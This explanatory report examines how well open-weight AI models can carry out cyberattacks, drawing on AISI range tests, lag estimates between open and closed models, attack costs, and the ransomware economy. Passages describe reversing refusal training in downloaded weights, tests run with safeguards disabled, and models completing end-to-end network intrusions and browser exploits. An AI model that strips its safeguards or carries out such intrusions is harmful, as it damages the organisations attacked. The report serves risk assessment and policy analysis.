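# AI hacking ability in open models: who could use it, and whether the law deters them

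## How break-ins work and what a downloadable model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. The best models of both kinds can now find software flaws and work through multi-step break-ins on test networks, but open-weight models reach the same level of ability later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the delay at four to seven months in mid-2026.

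Breaking into computers was a large criminal business well before then. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that cybercrime causes between $500 billion and $1 trillion in damage a year, a range he drew from two rough estimates. What a downloadable model adds to this business depends on which parts of an attack are hard for which attackers.

### An ordinary ransomware attack

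Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key the attacker holds. It hit Nevada's state government in 2025. According to The Record's report on the state's own review, an employee downloaded a system administration tool containing malware from a spoofed website on 14 May. The state did not discover the attack until August. Audacy's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* reports that employers could not run background checks on new hires, services took nearly a month to restore fully, and recovery cost at least $1.5 million. Nevada had backups it trusted and did not pay the ransom. It had still not identified the attacker when it published its review that November.

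The download gave the attacker first access, which usually means control of one machine or one account. That is seldom enough to hold an organisation to ransom, so the attacker moves through the network, mapping its connections and looking for an account with administrator's rights. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm, reports that ransomware groups now target the systems that control logins, the machines that host many virtual servers, and the backups. If the attacker destroys the backups, the victim has to either pay the ransom or rebuild its systems.

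Attackers then copy data out of the network, encrypt it in place, or do both. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly report on cybercrime, finds that the threat to publish stolen data is now a stronger reason for victims to pay than the loss of their files, because companies have become better at restoring lost data. Victims' own accounts only partly support this. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases and also stole it in 16%. Only 2% of victims faced extortion without encryption. Theft may be more common than victims reported, because a copied file is much easier to overlook than an encrypted one.

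Victims who pay a ransom usually do so in cryptocurrency. Criminals then pass the coins through mixing services, which pool many people's money to hide who sent what to whom, or move them quickly between blockchains. Swiss and German police shut down one such service, Cryptomixer, in November 2025. According to Europol, it had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016. Estimates of the typical ransom differ widely. Sophos reports a median payment of $769,000, while Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives $139,875 and reports that 69% of victims paid nothing. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, so neither number is a good guide to what a particular victim will face.

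### Who does which part

Few criminals carry out all of this themselves. Some, called initial access brokers, specialise in breaking into many organisations by cheap, high-volume methods, then sell or hand over the access. Other groups write the ransomware and run it as a service that includes a website for leaking stolen data, help with negotiation and a way to launder the money. Their customers, known as affiliates, carry out the attacks and give the group a share of each ransom.

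Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and says some are much harder to join than others. Some run public programmes open to almost anyone; access to one, LockBit 5.0, cost about $500. Others recruit only affiliates they consider skilled and trustworthy. A few, such as Cl0p, rely on a small circle that writes its own malware and runs its own attacks, which also leaves fewer traces of them in the records police seize from other criminals.

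In 2022, the median time between a broker's first access and a second group's arrival was more than eight hours. By 2025, Mandiant measured it at 22 seconds. Brokers increasingly work for a particular partner and install that partner's tools during the first infection, which removes the delay of a sale. An earlier break-in by somebody else was the starting point for 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, twice the previous year's share.

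A would-be extortionist who can't program can already rent malware and buy access to a victim's network. Qilin, one of the dominant ransomware brands of 2025, lets affiliates keep 80% to 85% of a ransom, among the highest shares on the market. Platforms compete for people who can complete an attack, which suggests that such people are scarcer than the software.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, in a system or in a way of working. The *Advent Glossary* (2018) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines it similarly. An exploit is a working way to use the weakness, often a piece of code. A patch is an update that removes the weakness. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists when attackers begin to use it. Google uses a slightly broader definition, which SecurityBrief Asia's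 *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026) explains. It counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it.

Attackers don't need any of this if they can persuade somebody to open an attachment or give up a password. Estimates of how often they do so depend on whose cases are counted.

| Source | Cases counted | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with deception |
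|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Ransomware victims, by survey | 18% | Malicious email 26%, phishing 24% |
| Verizon | Data breaches of all kinds | 31% | Phishing 16%, invented pretexts 6% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations of all kinds | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |

Deception is the most common way into ransomware victims' systems in the newest survey, though exploited flaws topped the same survey in each of the three previous years. Across all breaches, exploited flaws come first. Their lead over deception is probably smaller than it looks, because an entry such as "prior compromise" in Mandiant's figures doesn't show how the broker got in, and Mandiant lists malicious advertisements and fake browser updates among brokers' usual methods. Stolen passwords make up most of the remainder in Sophos' survey, at 23%.

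Attackers can also exploit flaws that are already known. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency lists as already under attack. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. An attacker who works within the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, doesn't need to discover a flaw himself.

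Zero-days are few by comparison. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, in line with the previous four years. Google tied nine of them to groups that were probably or certainly motivated by money, TechInformed reported. But attackers can use a single zero-day against many victims at once. Attackers linked to Cl0p exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software well before Oracle had a patch for it. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates that exploitation now begins an average of seven days before the patch. A few very early cases can skew that mean, but it still shows that prompt patching would not stop every attack.

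### The model, the agent framework and the computers

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they determine how it responds to input. By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. To open a connection or run a program, it needs an agent framework, which is ordinary software that gives the model a task, runs the command the model proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. The framework is separate from the model and may be open even when the model is closed. Much of what a model can achieve on a long task depends on how well it works with the framework.

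The third ingredient is computing power. An attacker needs only a modest amount, because running a finished model takes far less than the enormous amount needed to train a leading one. Saxe thought in 2026 that equipment small enough for a bedroom could run an open-weight model fairly close to the best available, and that a smaller one would probably run on his laptop. Renting is also cheap. AISI put the price of one long hacking test at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, compared with roughly $85 for either of two earlier closed Anthropic models.

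These arrangements differ in who can see what the user is doing. An attacker using a closed model may keep the framework on his own laptop, but every step still passes through the developer's servers. No step passes through those servers if he runs an open-weight model on his own hardware. A company that rents out open-weight models could monitor its customers, but a customer who objects can take the same model elsewhere.

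### What a developer gives up by publishing

"Open-weight" promises less than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many developers publish the weights and keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it. For misuse the weights are what matters, and a developer who publishes them loses four kinds of control:

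- The developer can no longer monitor use. Filters that stop a suspicious request work only where requests pass through the developer's hands.
- Bans stop working, because a person with a copy needs no account.
- Later fixes reach only those who want them. When someone finds a way round a closed model's safeguards, its developer can repair them for every user at once, whereas the owner of a downloaded copy can simply keep the old version.
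- Withdrawal becomes impossible. The US government held up two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for a while in 2026 because of their hacking ability. Saxe thinks that was a mistake, but it was at least a decision that somebody could take and later reverse.

The release of a model's weights can't be undone, because the weights are files that people can copy, and deleting the original leaves every copy in place. Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce against users nobody can see. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

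A downloaded model keeps its training, including any training to refuse harmful requests. AISI judges that people who have the weights can often reverse this refusal training easily, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore encourages open-weight developers to focus their efforts on the period before release and to warn those who will build on the model.

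People also get around the safeguards on closed models, and they have kept finding new methods as new models are released. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open one, can notice misuse and respond.

### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing model weights is strong, and AISI, whose job is to look for dangers, sets out much of it. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to its work, and pay only for computing. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. These features also help defenders, since a hospital or bank can use a model to search its software for flaws without showing that software to anyone else.

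The permanence of downloaded models helps legitimate users as well as criminals. A business that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier who may alter or retire it, while a hospital that downloads a model can keep using the same version.

The monetary value of open-weight models is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of these models specifically and reasoned from open-source software, which by one estimate contributes about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Open-weight models are widely used, however, and by July 2025 the main public repository, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generating models.

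Everyone who downloads a model gets the same file, but some gain more from it than others. A ransomware affiliate can already rent most of what he needs, and a state has its own hackers, while a newcomer may have neither. Which of them can now do something they couldn't do before? And since no developer can cut them off, are they held back by fear of arrest or retaliation, or only by the likelihood that the attack will fail?

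## What models can do, and how soon anyone can download it

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems without their owner's permission. News reports often use "hacking" for three different things: solving one technical problem, carrying out an attack from start to finish without help, and doing so against an organisation that monitors its network and tries to stop the attack. A model can be good at one and poor at another. It may easily work out how an unfamiliar program functions but, after a few hundred commands, lose track of the passwords it has collected. It may also get through an undefended network using methods so easy to detect that a security team would have blocked it within the first hour.

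AISI has tested models on hacking since 2023. It has one set of tests for single problems and another for whole attacks.

### Single tasks

AISI's "narrow" tasks work like capture-the-flag contests, in which a competitor breaks into a small purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of the 70. Another 25 typically require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. In the July 2026 comparison, each model had five attempts at every task and could use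 up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so this roughly limits how long it can work.

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at such tasks, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It had a larger budget, 50 million tokens per attempt.

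AISI also expresses progress in hours of human work. It assigns each task the time an expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

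Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means a little under a threefold increase each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and data from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in the same way, implies 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, scored well above either of AISI's curves.

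It is hard to tell how far above, because the tasks have become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

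A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens it can use. The Decoder describes a separate study of 291 tasks by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker who can pay for more tokens can therefore do longer tasks with the same model, and a test with a low token limit will underestimate what that attacker could do.

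### Whole attacks on test networks

A cyber range is a simulated network built to test whether an attacker can get through it from start to finish. "The Last Ones", the range AISI has used most in public, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, as a criminal would after buying it from a broker, and has up to 100 million tokens and no human help.

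The steps start with mapping the network and exploiting web applications, followed by stealing passwords, moving between machines, reverse engineering, compromising the system that builds the company's software and, finally, copying out data. TechInformed points out that the steps are not equal amounts of work, since the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that averages 16 steps has probably done much less than half the work.

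Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the first range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower centres on the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a model's name is an imperfect guide to what it can do.

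With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times could, by the usual statistical calculation, have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes may be luck. The stronger evidence is that every earlier model had failed to finish and several later ones succeeded. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best in 6 or 7 out of 10 attempts.

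AISI planted a route through The Last Ones for models to find, but its newest range, Zero Energy, has none. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a company network whose builders had tried to make it secure.

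Two OpenAI models did so, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are much less likely to be luck, because 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the test's conditions. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50 in model use. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's were 42.6 hours and $429.

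AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. But the first Astra models AISI tested solved it, less than eight months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the far easier Last Ones.

### What the test networks leave out

Nobody was defending these networks. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, a security team might notice a strange login and disconnect the machine, and the attacker may lose days of work. A model that tries fifty approaches until one works will produce many strange logins. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access to the network.

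That still describes many organisations. Verizon found that companies had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws already under attack, which suggests that weak defences are common. But the description doesn't fit a large bank with a security team on duty at night.

Zero Energy is a more realistic test with stronger controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching there either, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure the most a closed model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance in public use, where OpenAI's ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on.

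Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI uses a simple agent framework and limits how many tokens a model can use, and recent models in particular would probably do better with more tokens. Its July comparison also made no special effort to draw out each open-weight model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation, and AISI thinks this slightly understated what those models can do. A determined attacker might spend weeks adjusting the framework and instructions for one model and one kind of target.

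A test on an undefended network probably overstates a model's chance of success against a guarded one, but it may well understate what the same model could do on the same network with a bigger budget. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

Some sceptics said in 2026 that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The equal scores show only that two companies reached the same level in the same month. The lack of a catastrophe is more informative, because it suggests that a high score doesn't immediately lead to widespread damage. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and its public version has safeguards that were disabled for the tests, so the months after its launch are weak evidence about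 a model that nobody supervises.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

The capability lag is how many months after a closed model's release an open-weight model of equal ability comes out. AISI measured this lag in July 2026 by giving two leading Chinese open-weight models the tests it had already given to closed models. It then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

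On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The open models were further behind on long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stopped making progress, so its overall result was level with that of Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. From these results, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

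The estimate of 4 to 7 months understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the frontier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. The estimate therefore applies to the best open-weight model available, which is the right measure for an attacker who can choose among them. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has failed to keep a long plan together.

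A few weeks before AISI published these figures, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had already closed the gap. The next big release, Kimi K3, suggested that they had not. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their main test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working exploit. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome.

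Kimi K3 never reached that top stage. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Credit for the lower stages gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). For an attacker, Kimi K3's failure to reach the top stage matters more than its overall score, because an exploit that runs code can take over the machine rather than just crash the browser.

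Kimi K3, a downloadable model, did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model of any kind had done until Mythos Preview a little over three months earlier. Its average matched that of Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of five months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, reports similar results. Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenge in one of the suites, but Kimi K3 produced no verified solution on the hardest set.

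By September, the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3, an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that it has strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own caution was justified. Their ranking of GLM-5.3 among open models has independent support, though, because CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

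### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Anthropic had a better model by December, but AISI takes Mythos 5, which dates from June, to represent what closed models could do that month.

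On "Doing Life", a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. These scores come from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), which also reports that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. AISI published no equivalent price for Mythos 5.

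The results show that an open-weight model could complete attacks on a network with some protection, but differences of one success in ten are too small to show which model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes machines that ran antivirus software at all times and had the weaker ways of logging in switched off. No person was defending the network, and AISI cautions that the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended one.

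Both models used the same agent framework and the same standard security tools. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi did not refuse any requests. The test therefore shows what Mythos 5 could do if its safeguards failed, and what anyone could get from the released version of Kimi.

Neither model solved Zero Energy. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the best closed models were still clearly ahead in December.

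### Why the estimates differ

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Single tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Whole attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | Tasks of many lengths | 5.7 months |
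| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of several benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whole attacks, stronger defences | About 4–5 months |

The figures vary partly because the tests involve different tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks, where small mistakes accumulate and the model has to recover from them. The figure from an index that combines many tests therefore depends on the mix.

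The lag depends almost as much on the choice of dates. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and made the weights public in November, five months after Mythos 5. Faisal, writing in December, calls Mythos 5 a model from six months ago. The November date is the most relevant to misuse, because until then Moonshot could see what users did and close their accounts.

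The starting date is just as debatable. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during that period, according to Fasano and colleagues. A lag counted from a closed model's announcement measures how long defenders have to prepare. The lag would be shorter if counted from the day ordinary customers could use the model, and it could not be measured that way for a model that never reached the public.

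Open models also seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index since January 2026, compared with six to seven on the hacking index. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming, which would have left it strong on ordinary benchmarks but weak at exploits. This explanation fits the scores but rests on an accusation, and the larger gap in hacking could just as well come from a developer giving it little attention in training.

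### Why the lag can change

The lag between closed and open models rises and falls because new models arrive at intervals. If a closed model reaches some level in April and no open model matches it, the lag grows from one month in May to five months in September simply because time has passed. An open release that matches it then eliminates the lag in a day. An estimate made just after such a release will look precise but may be out of date within weeks.

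AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro repeated it, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held. But the Astra models have since made another jump, and open models might take less or more time to match this one. Much depends on a handful of companies, which could, for example, leave material on cyberattacks out of a model's training or stop publishing the weights of their best models.

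Even if open models stay a fixed number of months behind the best models, the difference in ability can grow. If the length of task that the best models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind roughly a third as long. Those ratios stay the same as the tasks get longer. At some point the open model can carry out a complete attack on a real company, and from then on it matters less that a closed model can do something harder.

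GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the second half of November 2026. If the lag remained between four and seven months, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would arrive between late March and late June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but it agrees with the NCSC's expectation, quoted by Martin, that the abilities of today's best closed models will reach open-weight models in 2027.

### Whether computing costs keep attackers out

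Prices published since April 2026 mostly suggest that the cost of running such a model would not keep it from most attackers once its weights are public. Some people had doubted this, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that month, when Mythos Preview was announced, that the models' size and running costs would keep them from most attackers. His argument was reasonable at the time, because a very large model needs far more memory than a home computer has.

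In AISI's July tests, a full run on a range cost no more than about $46 with either open-weight model. On single tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but used other suppliers for the open models, so its own bills may have differed.

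Those cheap runs did not complete an attack, however. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. The $42 for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative because it is the cost of an attack that worked, but an attacker also has to pay for the failures. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At $42 a run and 3 successes in 10, that is $140, assuming that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. On the harder version of the range, with 1 success in 10, it is $420.

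Either sum is small for a criminal. Access to the LockBit ransomware service costs about $500, and the lower of the two estimates of a typical ransom in 2025 and 2026 was close to $140,000. Even exploits for a major browser have become affordable to build. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 built them for roughly $1,000 each.

Lambert's argument is stronger for attackers who insist on privacy. All of these prices are for models rented from a company, which could monitor its customers. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to buy or rent suitable hardware, keep it running and pay for it even when it is idle. That costs much more than a few dollars per run, and setting it up takes some skill. The expense and skill required are a serious obstacle for a teenager but a minor one for an established ransomware group.

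Even this obstacle tends to shrink. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. The finding concerned general ability. Hacking ability may take longer to reach small models, because open models lag further behind in hacking and long attacks are hard for small models. If the pattern held for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on a good home computer by about April 2027.

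Cost still limits how much an attacker can do. At $42 a run, ten attempts on each of a thousand networks would cost $420,000, and searching for unknown flaws in large programs can take many more runs than attacking one small network. A criminal with a few hundred dollars can try a handful of targets, not the thousands that a government or a rich gang can afford.

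## Why hacking differs from earlier fears about open models

Hacking is at least the third danger that people have given as a reason to keep model weights private, after disinformation and biological weapons. Neither of those has produced the disaster that the most worried commentators expected, which is a fair reason to be sceptical of the warning about hacking. But some of the reasons those disasters haven't happened don't apply to breaking into computers.

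### Disinformation and biological weapons

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Later models wrote far better, and propagandists did use them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, but that its models had not noticeably enlarged their audiences. Propagandists could already produce text for little money, but they lacked readers who believed them.

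The release of GPT-4 in 2023 shifted the worry to biology. People feared that a chatbot might guide someone with little training through making a pathogen, and that nobody would be monitoring the conversation if the model was open-weight. Two experiments tested early versions of this idea. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack plans made by teams with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The same year, OpenAI gave related tasks to 100 biology experts and students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

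Those results applied to the models of the time. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new closed model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help. The fear of biological attacks is therefore unresolved. Such attacks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of how likely they are.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Nathan Lambert writes that both waves of concern came and went, but he concedes that one fear about open models came true. Anyone can now use a downloadable image model to make sexual deepfakes of a real person without consent. These images do harm by themselves, whereas a propagandist still needs an audience and a would-be bioterrorist still needs a laboratory. Hacking is closer to the deepfake case, and Lambert found its dangers far more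 tangible than the ones people discussed when GPT-4 came out.

### Marginal risk and uplift

Uplift is how much more a given attacker can do with a model than without it. The two biology experiments measured it directly by comparing people who had a model with people who did not. AISI's cyber ranges instead measure what a model can do alone, with no person taking part. The results are a rough guide to how much a beginner would gain from the model, but a poor guide to how much an expert would gain.

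Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the idea central to this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps: name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how hard the new risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. When they applied this to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because defenders could use AI too. They wrote more than a year before any model could complete one of AISI's expert-level tasks, so that judgement is now less reliable than their method.

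The relation between the two terms is easier to see in a formula. If attackers of type i make nᵢ attempts a year, succeed with probability pᵢ and cause an average loss of Lᵢ each time, the expected yearly harm is

H = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × Lᵢ

and the marginal risk of a release is H with the release minus H without it. Uplift mainly raises p, though an easier attack may also tempt more people to try, which raises n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang attacks 500 organisations a year and succeeds against 4% of them. If a model raises that rate to 5%, the gang gains five victims. Suppose also that 200 beginners try once each and that the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Their uplift is tenfold, but together they gain fewer than two victims.

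The marginal risk of releasing a model also depends on which models are already available. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, the marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro is only the harm that the better model adds. Each developer in a long series of releases can correctly say that its own model added little risk, even if the releases together added a great deal. A government deciding whether to restrict open models in general would have to compare the present with a world that had none of them.

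### How much of the attack is software

A model can explain how to start an epidemic, but a person still has to obtain the materials and handle them competently, whereas hacking requires sending the right data to the right machine, which a model in an agent framework can do itself. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language company blog, summarises a different kind of trial by Anthropic. Within a day, and with less than an hour of a human expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's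 computer.

A web page like that does no harm until someone visits it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) makes this objection about a very similar exploit that Epoch AI built for Firefox with the same model. After finding the flaw, the attacker must still get people worth robbing to visit the page, and then make use of what he steals. A ransomware gang must also negotiate and launder money.

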